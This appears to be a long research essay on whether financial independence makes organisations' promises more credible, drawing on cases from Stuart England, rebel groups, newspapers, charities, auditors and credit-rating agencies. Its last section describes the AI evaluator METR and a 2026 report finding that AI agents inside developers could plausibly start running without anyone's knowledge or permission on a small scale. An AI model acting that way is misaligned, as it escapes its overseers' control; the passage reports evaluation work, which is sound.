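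This reply is persuasive about the amount of borrowing, which rose too suddenly for a gradual improvement in financial markets to explain it well. It is less persuasive about the long fall in interest rates. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, collected the rates that the Corporation of London, the city's governing body, paid its lenders between 1638 and 1683. They fell in parallel with rates in Amsterdam and briefly reached 4 per cent around 1680, well before the Revolution. London's rates diverged from Amsterdam's after 1688 and stayed apart until the 1730s. Some of the later decline in the government's rate may therefore have been a return to a trend that began under the Stuarts.

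The Corporation was itself a chartered body with a good deal of autonomy. Sussman attributes its low borrowing costs to its being more credible than the Crown. Wealthy merchants ran it, and people of that class were also among its lenders, so it was independent of the king but not of its creditors. Although its lenders trusted it, the cost of rebuilding London after the fire of 1666 left it short of money, and in 1683 it defaulted by suspending interest on its unsecured debt.

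Cox (2020) argues in *British state development after the Glorious Revolution* that the Revolution made only the military and tax-raising side of government credible. The civil side was no more credible than before, and Parliament did not gain full control of the civil budget until 1831. If he is right, dependence on Parliament made promises believable where Parliament held the money and did little elsewhere. An organisation may likewise depend on its customers for one activity and on nobody for another.

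### Income that nobody has to grant

Rulers with their own income could still find lenders. Cox notes that Castile's long-term debt grew from 5 million ducats in 1515 to 83 million in 1600, while royal revenue grew about fifteenfold. Some of that revenue came from the king's silver and gold mines in the New World, and some from taxes he could raise without asking anyone. Lenders evidently thought he could pay. Philip II nevertheless suspended payments to his short-term creditors several times in the second half of the century.

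Political scientists have applied a similar idea to modern oil exporters. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, meaning one that regularly receives large payments from abroad for a natural resource. Later writers argued that a government that lives on oil does not need to tax its citizens much, so it has less reason to bargain with them, and they have less to withhold if it breaks its promises. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more authoritarian. The theory probably explains some governments better than others,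 and it concerns democracy more directly than whether governments keep particular promises.

### Armed groups with money to pay their recruits

Armed groups are closer to the subject, because they are non-state actors and most need some restraint to keep civilian support. Jeremy Weinstein compared four of them in *Inside Rebellion* (2007), using interviews with former fighters and civilians and records of violence.

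The National Resistance Army in Uganda began its war in 1981 with very little money and few weapons, and relied on villagers for food, shelter and information. It had a strict code of conduct and executed some of its own soldiers for serious crimes against civilians. Renamo, in Mozambique, got its start from the Rhodesian security services and later received arms and supplies from South Africa. It looted and killed on a huge scale. In Peru, the national organisation of the Maoist Shining Path had few resources, while its committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley collected money from the cocaine trade.

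Weinstein's explanation starts with recruitment. Leaders cannot easily tell a committed recruit from one who wants to get rich. A group with plenty of money can pay its fighters at once, so it attracts people who care mostly about pay and loot. A poor group can only promise rewards later, perhaps after victory, which deters anyone who does not believe in the cause or trust the leaders. Once the fighting starts, the poor group also has to keep civilians willing to feed and hide its members, whereas the rich group can buy or import what it needs.

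Wealth can therefore weaken a group's restraint in two ways. It lowers P, because the group can manage without civilians' goodwill, and it raises G, because it brings in members who gain more from looting. The second effect has no real counterpart in the story of the English Crown, but it may have one in other organisations. A charity or company that becomes rich may start to attract staff who care less about its founding promises.

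Four cases can show that a proposed mechanism operated, but not how large its effect is on average or how often it occurs. The Peruvian pair is especially useful because both parts of the movement shared an ideology and fought the same government. But a coca-growing valley full of traffickers differs from the highlands in many ways besides money. Renamo's sponsors wanted to destabilise Mozambique, which could explain much of Renamo's violence even if rich groups usually behaved well. Poverty may have made the poorer wing of Shining Path more selective about whom it killed, but its fighters still massacred 69 people in and around the town of Lucanamarca in April 1983.

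Macartan Humphreys and Weinstein had tested part of the argument on a larger scale in *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War* (2006), using a survey of more than a thousand former fighters in Sierra Leone. They found more abuse in areas where units had recruited with material rewards, were ethnically divided, or lacked ways to punish indiscipline. This supports the link between material rewards and abuse within one war, but commanders who were already indifferent to civilians may have been the most inclined to recruit with loot.

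### When the money comes from a foreign government

Outside money seems to remove a group's need for local goodwill, but the funder may become a new enforcer of the group's promises. *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014), by Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood, examines this by combining data on foreign governments' support for rebel groups with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's counts of civilians deliberately killed by armed groups. These counts begin in 1989 and omit unreported deaths and most abuses short of killing.

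The researchers expected foreign support to lead to more killing of civilians, because a group with a foreign sponsor needs less from the local population. They also expected the sponsor's identity to matter, and found strong evidence that it did. Support from democracies, especially those with active human rights lobbies, was less dangerous to civilians than support from governments without domestic critics who may object to arming a group that kills civilians. A sponsor that cares about abuse can threaten to cut off money and weapons, and the group has reason to take the threat seriously because it needs them.

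Groups with several state sponsors tended to commit more abuse. The study's explanation is that no single sponsor can restrain such a group, since a group that loses one sponsor can turn to the others. Financial independence means being able to lose any one source of money and carry on. Here, that ability weakened restraint because it left each sponsor with less power to punish.

The evidence is observational, and democracies may choose to support groups that already behave better. The study also measures conduct, and many of the groups had never promised anything. Still, it gives a reason to doubt any general rule about outside funding. A sponsor who wants terror puts pressure on the group it funds to break its promises, while a government worried about its own voters may hold the group to them.

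### Promises that armed groups sign

Some armed groups make formal commitments. Only states can join the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so in 2000 a Swiss non-governmental organisation called Geneva Call began to offer armed groups a separate Deed of Commitment. A group that signs the deed on mines promises never to use, make, stockpile or transfer them, and to cooperate in clearing them. Geneva Call later added deeds on protecting children, preventing sexual violence and protecting health care. The group's leaders and Geneva Call both sign the deed, and the Canton of Geneva keeps it. Dozens of groups have signed the deed on mines, including the Sudan People's Liberation Movement, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Polisario Front in Western Sahara.

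The deed lets Geneva Call check whether a group is keeping its promise. Signatories report on what they have done and agree to allow visits and inspections. Geneva Call also uses information from local organisations and others working in the area. When somebody alleges a breach, it can investigate on site, as it did in the Philippines in 2009 after accusations that the Moro Islamic Liberation Front had laid mines. Investigating is difficult in wartime, because governments can refuse access and it is often hard to establish who laid a particular mine. Geneva Call can publicise a confirmed breach, but it cannot fine the group or arrest anyone.

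Polisario, for example, signed the deed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by early 2019, in stages and in front of observers. Pascal Bongard and Jonathan Somer, who both worked at Geneva Call, judged in 2011 that signatories had largely complied with the ban. Geneva Call has an interest in its programme's success. Groups may also have decided to give up mines before signing, so a good record does not prove that the deed changed their behaviour.

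Polisario had good reasons to look like a responsible government, because it relies heavily on Algeria, a party to the mine treaty, and wants other governments to recognise Western Sahara as a state. It also gave up its mines during a ceasefire, when it had less military use for them, so G was probably small for most of that time. The case is consistent with the idea that needing others makes a promise more believable, but it does not test that idea.

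Researchers have studied other reasons for signing and complying. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and colleagues (2018), in *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors*, examined how groups and governments influence each other's decisions on mines. Hyeran Jo, in *Compliant Rebels* (2015), found that groups seeking legitimacy at home or abroad were more likely to respect the laws of war. Neither was designed to isolate the effect of a signatory's finances, and it is still unknown whether richer or more independent groups comply less with the deeds. A useful test would compare groups that signed the same deed and faced similar military conditions but had different sources of income.

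### Independence from everyone

The worked example can now include the cost of losing an enforcer. The organisation would still gain 10 (G) by breaking its promise, and it kept its word once new income had made it independent only of the party pressuring it.

Suppose the organisation now becomes independent of everyone, perhaps because a large endowment means it no longer needs donors, customers or lenders. The pressuring party can hardly hurt it, so L falls to 5. The people who would have punished a breach can hardly hurt it either, so P falls to 12. The organisation now loses 5 by keeping the promise and only 2 (12 − 10) by breaking it, so it prefers to break it.

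| Position of the organisation | L | P | Cost of keeping (L) | Cost of breaking (P − G) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on the pressuring party | 60 | 50 | 60 | 40 | Break |
| Independent of the pressuring party only | 30 | 50 | 30 | 40 | Keep |
| Independent of everyone | 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 | Break |

The organisation in the last row is the richest and safest of the three, and could survive the pressure most easily. Its promise fails because the extra independence reduced L by only 25 but P by 38. A new source of money makes a promise more believable if it reduces L by more than P, and less believable if it reduces P by more than L. An outsider cannot tell which has happened from the size of an organisation's reserves. The outsider has to know whom the organisation no longer needs, and whether those parties wanted it to keep or break the promise.

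## What do charities, newspapers and ordinary companies show?

Researchers have compared organisations with different sources of funding, or organisations that suddenly gained or lost a source. Most of these researchers measured outcomes such as which newspapers left a political party, which charities survived a new law and how many accidents airlines had. These outcomes are only indirect evidence of whether an organisation will keep its promises.

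### Newspapers that left their parties

In the early 1880s most American newspapers were openly affiliated with the Republicans or the Democrats. A party paper got public printing contracts, access to politicians, and readers whom the party urged to subscribe. In return it had to support the party's decisions and leave out opposing views. The contracts could be large. Brooklyn, for example, could pay four official party papers up to $100,000 for publishing its new laws. In 1872 the *Detroit Free Press* risked losing its place as the party's paper when it refused to back Horace Greeley, the Democratic candidate for president. Its editor had to raise capital and buy out an owner who disagreed with him.

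Petrova (2011), in *Newspapers and Parties*, asked whether advertising income freed newspapers from this arrangement, and found that independent papers were more common where advertising paid better. In a working paper with the same title, Petrova (2009) used trade directory data on the advertising rates, circulation and declared politics of 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885. She measured the profitability of advertising by comparing its price with the number of copies sold, and accounted for lasting differences between counties. When local profitability rose by one standard deviation, a newspaper became 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent. By her calculation, rising advertising rates explained about a third of the growth in independent papers in her sample.

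Advertisers might have been drawn to papers that were already independent. To test for this, Petrova also predicted each city's advertising rates from those in other places, and looked separately at new papers, which had no history with a party. The results were similar. In Massachusetts, she used local rules on billboards and handbills. Restrictions on billboards pushed advertisers towards newspapers, and many towns adopted them after an 1873 scandal over a patent medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. In this analysis, a rise of one standard deviation made independence 44 to 73 percentage points more likely. This is hard to reconcile with the other estimates, and Petrova suspects measurement error, so the Massachusetts figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

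There are two explanations of why advertising helped. One is that many small advertisers replaced one large patron, which lowered L in the condition, so an editor who wanted to speak freely could afford to. The other is that advertisers pay for readers, and a paper that slants its news loses some of them. Advertising would then also have raised P, because giving in to the party cost more. Petrova found that independent weeklies, unlike independent dailies, had smaller circulations than party papers. Weeklies made up about 90 per cent of the sample, so the second explanation probably doesn't fit most of it. For most papers, the evidence is more consistent with editors who valued their freedom or found readers whom the party papers had neglected.

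Calling a newspaper independent is something like a promise to its readers, and many papers broke it. In Petrova's data, 280 papers changed from partisan to independent and 259 changed from independent to partisan. Papers in financial trouble made most of the changes in both directions, and many of those that joined a party had started out as independents only a year or two before. This supports the idea that keeping such a promise requires financial security. But a label is a loose promise, and the data do not show whether a party had pressed these papers or whether readers punished them for switching.

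Newspapers were less likely to be independent where parties had more to offer them, even if advertising rates were high. County seats had higher advertising rates than other towns in the same county but fewer independent papers, because county governments had printing contracts to award. New papers were also more likely to be partisan in presidential election years.

### When the government is the advertiser

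Advertisers can also use their spending to control a newspaper. When the Argentine newspaper *Río Negro* reported a bribery scandal involving the governor of Neuquén province in December 2002, the province withdrew nearly all its advertising. Almost five years later, in 2007, Argentina's Supreme Court ruled that this violated the paper's right to free speech.

Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, looked for the same pattern at the national level in the four main Argentine newspapers from April 1998 to December 2007. For each month, they compared how much front-page space each paper gave to corruption in the current government with what the government had spent on advertising in that paper. Official spending figures began only in 2000, so they estimated earlier spending from the space that government advertisements took up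 on two random days.

A one-standard-deviation rise in government advertising was associated with 0.23 of a front page less corruption coverage that month. Part of the raw correlation was political, since left-wing presidents advertised more in left-wing papers, which also covered their scandals less. But the 0.23 estimate compares each newspaper with itself under the same president, which removes the effect of any lasting affinity between paper and president. The researchers found no similar link for scandals in the police, the church or the trade unions, which fits the idea that the advertising bought better coverage for the government specifically.

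They do not claim to have shown that it did. The government may have preferred not to advertise next to stories about its own corruption. Scandals may also have sold more copies and attracted private advertisers, whose ads left less room for the government's.

The newspapers that received more government money gave scandals less space, but did not clearly take longer to first report them. Readers can easily notice when a newspaper ignores a story its rivals are covering, but a story that runs for three days instead of five looks like ordinary editorial judgement. If a newspaper had promised to cover politicians without favour, this kind of breach would be very hard to detect.

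Di Tella and Franceschelli also roughly estimated what giving in would cost. If the correlations were causal, it would take 1.15 million pesos of government advertising to remove one front page of corruption coverage in a month, and the two largest papers would lose 2.07 million pesos in sales as a result. The lost sales would exceed the advertising revenue unless printing fewer copies saved about half a peso a copy. A small change in advertising revenue or lost sales could therefore decide whether a newspaper gives in.

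A newspaper's share of income from the government would not show all of this pressure. Government advertisements made up 29 per cent of advertising in *Página 12* in April 2004, and less than 5 per cent in *Clarín*, the country's best-selling daily. But *Clarín* depended on the government in other ways. When its owner defaulted on its dollar debts and creditors threatened to take it over, Congress capped foreign stakes in cultural businesses at 30 per cent. Private advertisers may not be independent of the government either. The magazine *Noticias* sued after the government refused to advertise in it, and its editor reported that private advertising then fell by half, although circulation was growing.

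### Charities that lost a funder

Ethiopia's government could control charities without funding them, by restricting where their money came from. A 2009 law allowed only groups that raised at least 90 per cent of their budget inside the country to work on human rights, democracy and similar subjects. Most rights groups relied on foreign donors, so they had to find local money, change their work or close.

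For *Who Survived?*, Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015) interviewed activists and officials in Ethiopia in 2011 and compared what groups did before and after the law. Most local human rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" charities, which existed mainly on paper. The number of registered organisations had fallen by 45 per cent by 2011, according to a summary by INCLUDE, a research platform on African development policy, but the number of local groups alone fell by about a quarter, from 2,275 to 1,701. Of the rights-focused groups whose later status the paper lists, only seven still worked specifically on human rights.

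Many of the survivors changed their stated purpose. INCLUDE reports that ActionAid Ethiopia replaced its mission, "To eradicate absolute poverty, inequality and denial of rights", with a statement about poor people that suited the new law better. Others relabelled human rights work as development and carried on with some of it. An outsider who judged them by their mission statements would have seen a broken commitment where perhaps only the wording had changed. Other organisations changed their work as well as their wording.

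This is strong evidence that losing funders can stop an organisation from doing what it set out to do, as resource dependence theory predicts. Even a group with twenty foreign donors was vulnerable, because a single law could cut them all off at once. The government also decided which funding counted as local. For example, it included money from a European Commission fund that it ran jointly with the Commission.

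Savings were no safer. The regulator froze the bank accounts of the Ethiopian Human Rights Council, one of the best-known rights groups. Dupuy and colleagues think that weak support among ordinary Ethiopians left such groups vulnerable. Money from local donors would have been harder to ban, and those donors might also have objected if the government closed the groups.

The study can't separate the effects of losing money from those of the threat of punishment, since the same law brought both. It also didn't examine whether rich groups kept specific promises better than poor groups did. It does note that some Russian groups refused to adjust when their government labelled them "foreign agents", even though refusing was expensive.

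Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019 and let rights groups take foreign money again. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied eleven organisations for its 2026 policy brief, *Seven Years On*. Ten of them called access to foreign funding the most important result of the reform, and seven said the new rules had made them more confident about advocacy. The sample is small and excludes groups that closed for good under the old law. The new law also made registration more predictable, so the money may not be the only reason for the greater confidence.

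### A charity that could afford to refuse

On 17 June 2016 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said it would take no more money from the European Union or its member states, in protest at their deal with Turkey to keep refugees away. According to MSF's *EU States' Dangerous Approach to Migration puts Asylum in Jeopardy Worldwide* (2016), it had received €19 million from EU institutions and €37 million from member states in 2015. This €56 million was about 4 per cent of its annual income of roughly €1.4 billion.

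MSF could give up a few funders who might want favours because 92 per cent of its funding came from private sources, including 5.7 million individual supporters, as UK Fundraising's *MSF stops accepting funding from the EU and its member states* (2016) reported. L is low because no single supporter mattered much, and millions of people scattered across many countries can hardly agree on a demand. P may still be high, because they can all stop giving if they lose faith in the charity, for example because it granted favours to a funder.

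MSF's income did not suffer in the long run. The private share rose to 95 per cent in 2016, according to its *2016 figures*, and to 98 per cent of €2.6 billion in 2025, according to its *International Emergency Fund Report 2025*. Some of this growth may have come from people who admired the refusal, in which case refusing cost MSF less than the value of the lost grants.

Under an older rule, MSF refuses funds from governments directly involved in the conflicts to which it responds, as MSF's *Financial Report 2016* (2019) states. The decision about the EU went well beyond that rule, so it was a new commitment rather than a test of an old one. The decision also doesn't show that private money made MSF independent-minded, because MSF built up its private income to be independent. A charity with the same donors but less conviction might have kept the €56 million and said nothing.

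### A neutral organisation that lives on government money

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) seems to contradict all this. It visits prisoners, traces missing people and brings aid to both sides in wars, and it promises to favour neither. Yet governments provide roughly four-fifths of its money, and for many years the United States has been the largest donor. Some of its main donors fight in these wars or arm those who do.

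Part of the explanation is that the donors are paying for neutrality. A government that wants someone to visit its captured soldiers needs an organisation that the enemy will let in. If the ICRC took its donors' side, it would lose access to the other side's prisons and much of its value to the donors. The Geneva Conventions, which nearly every state has joined, also give it a recognised role as an impartial body. Donors could put pressure on the ICRC, but they often help enforce its promise of neutrality too. The armed groups and governments on the other side contribute little or no money, but they can also enforce the promise because they can close the roads and the prisons.

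Donors do not get seats on the ICRC's governing Assembly, either. The Assembly consists of up to 25 Swiss citizens, who choose new members themselves. The share of its income that comes from governments makes the organisation look dependent, but it looks much less so when judged by how much control funders gain.

These protections have not always been enough. In October 1942 the committee considered a public appeal that touched on the deportation of civilians without naming Germany. Most members favoured it at first, but the committee dropped it after Philipp Etter, a member who was also president of Switzerland that year, argued against it. Swiss officials feared for their country's neutrality. The ICRC depended on Switzerland for its location, people and diplomatic protection as much as for money, so a larger endowment might not have changed the vote.

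Reliance on government money has also left the ICRC's work vulnerable to cuts, even where its neutrality holds. In November 2025 it announced that it would cut its 2026 budget by 17 per cent and shed about 2,900 jobs as donors reduced aid. It can keep its promise not to take sides with a smaller staff, but it may have to leave some prisoners unvisited. A promise not to do something usually survives a loss of income better than a promise to provide a service. But many promises of restraint also depend partly on income, because an organisation has to pay people to test, check or supervise what it does.

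### Companies with little to lose

Researchers studying companies have mostly asked whether financially stronger ones behave more safely. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower operating profits tended to have more accidents and minor safety incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller carriers. An airline short of cash may put off maintenance or train its crews less, but accident records alone cannot show which happened. Such estimates are uncertain because serious accidents are rare, and a 1986 study of American airlines by Devra Golbe found no clear link.

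In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Qiping Xu and Taehyun Kim (2022) had more frequent data, because American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. Badly run companies may both pollute more and have trouble borrowing, so Xu and Kim used three events that changed companies' access to money for reasons unrelated to their pollution. Companies released less when money became easier to get, especially where regulators and other outsiders were watching less closely.

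Their explanation is that a company weighs the cost of cleaning up today against the fines and lawsuits it may face later. When cash is scarce, saving it today is worth more, so G rises. Another reason does not depend on impatience. A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, so the owners of a nearly bankrupt company may have little to fear from a penalty that would badly hurt the owners of a healthy one. If a spill brought a $50 million fine, the owners of a company worth $200 million would lose the full $50 million, but the owners of one worth $5 million would lose only $5 million, and its creditors would bear the rest.

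Money can therefore also raise P, by giving enforcers something to take, an effect that the argument about hostages left out.

In both studies, an outside authority set the standards. Aviation officials require airlines to maintain their aircraft, and environmental law lets victims of pollution sue. Xu and Kim's result may therefore be weak evidence about a company that has promised to do more than the law requires, when nobody can fine it for breaking that promise. A profitable airline also depends on its passengers, who can book with another airline after a crash. Rose measured profits, and Xu and Kim measured access to finance. Both are related to financial independence but are not the same as it.

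### When a company misses its own target

The studies so far associate secure funding with freedom from outside control, and with some safer conduct. To show that secure funding also makes promises more believable, a researcher would need a public promise made before the organisation's finances changed, a financial change unrelated to the promise, and a way to check whether the organisation then kept it. Such cases are rare. Organisations often word their promises too vaguely for anyone to tell when they have broken them, and those that expect trouble may never make one.

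Corporate emissions targets are easier to check, because many have a number and a date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies that had set themselves targets for 2020. Of these, 633 reported meeting their target and 88 missed it. The other 320, or 31 per cent of the total, stopped reporting on their targets before the outcome was known.

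Missing a target had almost no visible consequences. The researchers found press coverage of the failure for only three of the 88 companies. They found no significant reaction in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. But announcing the targets was associated with better coverage and better ratings.

In the condition, P was close to zero for many of these companies. For them L hardly matters, and they will keep a promise only if doing so costs little or their managers want to. The 61 per cent that reported success do not refute this, because companies that choose their own targets can choose easy ones. The pandemic also helped some of them by cutting output and travel in 2020. Most of the information came from the companies themselves, which raises the same question as an audit paid for by the firm being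 audited.

The study was not designed to compare companies with more and less money of their own, so it does not establish what effect financial independence has. It does suggest looking first at whether anyone notices when a promise is broken, because if nobody does, a richer organization is no more bound by its promise than a poorer one.

### Ben & Jerry's

At the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's, the people responsible for keeping a promise did not control the money. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company for $326 million in 2000, the two sides agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep an independent board responsible for its social mission and for protecting the integrity of the brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and appointed the chief executive. The board chose most of its own members, so Unilever could not simply fill it with its own appointees.

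The arrangement worked without much public conflict for about twenty years. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories because sales there were inconsistent with its values. Several American states responded by selling or restricting their investments in Unilever. The board had made the decision, but most of the financial pressure fell on Unilever, the parent company, which had never wanted it.

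In June 2022 Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to its local licensee, who could keep selling in the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's board sued, arguing that Unilever had no right to override it. In August a federal judge refused to block the deal because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December, and the sale remained in place.

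Despite the settlement, Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of stopping it from publicly supporting Palestinian refugees and a ceasefire in Gaza. In 2025 it also accused Unilever of deciding to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, over his support for the brand's social mission. Unilever disputed the accusations. In September 2025 co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned after 47 years, saying that the independence Unilever had promised was gone.

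Unilever separated its ice-cream business in December 2025, and Ben & Jerry's became part of the new Magnum Ice Cream Company. A contract had given Ben & Jerry's board its authority, but Magnum was changing who could exercise it. Magnum said that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria for serving, citing an audit of the charitable foundation connected with Ben & Jerry's. She rejected this as an attempt to discredit her. That month Magnum also introduced a nine-year limit on board service, which ruled out Mittal and two other long-standing members.

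The board's legal rights let it take Unilever to court twice and make the dispute public, which an ordinary subsidiary could not have done. But courts are slow, and an owner that controls operations can sell a business or replace a manager before a court rules. An endowment would have helped the board pay its lawyers for longer, but it would not have provided the factories, the licences or the power to appoint the chief executive, and these mattered more for a promise about where to sell ice cream. Some companies avoid this division of power by giving a foundation enough voting shares to control the whole business.

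## Does it matter who pays for the checking?

Enforcers can act only on breaches they find out about, and a company that reports on its own promises can stop reporting. An outside auditor makes this harder. But in most markets the company under audit chooses the auditor and pays its fee, so an auditor that reports a breach may lose the client.

A simple calculation shows when honesty pays. Let F be the future fees an auditor loses by reporting honestly, D what it loses if someone catches it in a false report, and q the chance of being caught. The auditor does at least as well by telling the truth when

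qD ≥ F

Suppose an auditor has fifteen clients who all pay the same. If it reports honestly, it loses one of them. If it reports falsely and is discovered, it loses its licence and so all fifteen. Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is at least one in fifteen, or about 7 per cent. But other clients may also leave once they hear that the auditor is strict. If all of them left, the auditor would lose as much from an honest report as from a discovered false one, and honesty would pay only if discovery were certain.

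### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with this system. Before it began, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Measuring a typical textile plant's pollution properly would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

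The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system and left the rest to hire their own auditors as before. Each plant in the reformed group had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

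Under the old system, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Readings for particles in chimney smoke were especially inaccurate. Auditors put 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks put 59 per cent over. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, a passing range that was perhaps high enough to look real.

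The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the reformed rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the reformed group also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly by putting less into the water. However, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off over 70 per cent of the time. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit,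 it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Better information changed behaviour where a penalty was likely, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise is often unlikely to face one.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. They doubt that a central pool would have achieved much alone. Plants that could still choose their auditors would have looked for lenient ones, and without back-checks an auditor could have taken the higher fee and skipped the measurements. Some separate evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the bonuses began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group, so something else that changed then could have contributed.

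### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings offer a cleaner, though unplanned, test of whether it matters who pays. A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

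Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Jiang and colleagues, summarizing their work on bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. That cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which was worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

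The comparison with Moody's largely rules out a change in the economy, which should have affected both agencies' ratings of a bond, though S&P may have changed in other ways around the same time. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher grade. If issuers who paid had earned better ratings by giving S&P better information, it is hard to see why only these issuers would have benefited. These results are fairly strong evidence that payment by itself can influence a checker, although the effect was much smaller than in Gujarat, where some auditors were apparently inventing their figures.

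Changing who pays for the checking helps only if the new payer wants accurate results, and investors can also want a rating to be too high. Regulations often make institutions hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an institution that wants the higher interest on risky bonds benefits if an agency rates them generously. The draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields.

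### Other ways to keep a paid auditor honest

Companies all over the world choose and pay the accountants who check their books, and the system works often enough for investors to rely on it. Its defenders can point out that an accountant stands to lose more than a client's business. Investors can sue over a false audit, and a regulator can take away the accountant's right to practise. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. In terms of the inequality, such measures raise D and q enough to outweigh F.

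The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that ratings paid for by issuers give investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives would. As evidence, it cites the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when mortgage securities with higher ratings still defaulted less often than those with lower ones. This suggests that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. But they could have done that while rating all of them too highly, which is the error one would expect from a conflict of interest.

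Rotation instead lowers F, because an auditor who must soon give up a client has fewer future fees to protect. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies that had been with an agency longer got better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but were no less likely to default. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would have justified.

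Gujarat had licensing and rotation rules for auditors long before the experiment. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm for filing inaccurate reports. Auditors lied anyway, because hardly anyone repeated their measurements. With q close to zero, the size of D made little difference. Rotation helped little because each plant chose its next auditor and would avoid one known to be strict. A paid auditor can be reliable, but only if someone who does not depend on the client sometimes checks the auditor's work.

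### An evaluator that takes no fee

Organisations that check AI developers have to decide what support to accept from them. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of their systems. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and it also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading developers or donations made at their direction. It also does not accept payment for its risk assessments.

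This policy makes the work harder to fund. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, explains that it has to compete with developers for staff, because the people needed to judge developers' increasingly complex safety arguments might otherwise work for those developers. Donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may also be keener to fund alarming findings than reassuring ones, and having many donors offers limited protection if most of them share that fear.

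METR gets none of its income from the developers, but they give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models for which they normally charge by the amount of text processed. They also control access to their unreleased models. If a foundation stops giving, METR can look for another, but only OpenAI can let it test an unreleased OpenAI model. Resource dependence theory would therefore predict that developers have a great deal of power over METR, wherever its money comes from.

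METR's early work shows how much a developer's terms can limit an evaluator. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it asked people not to call the tests audits.

By 2026 METR had won better terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation very hard to stop. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the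 report.

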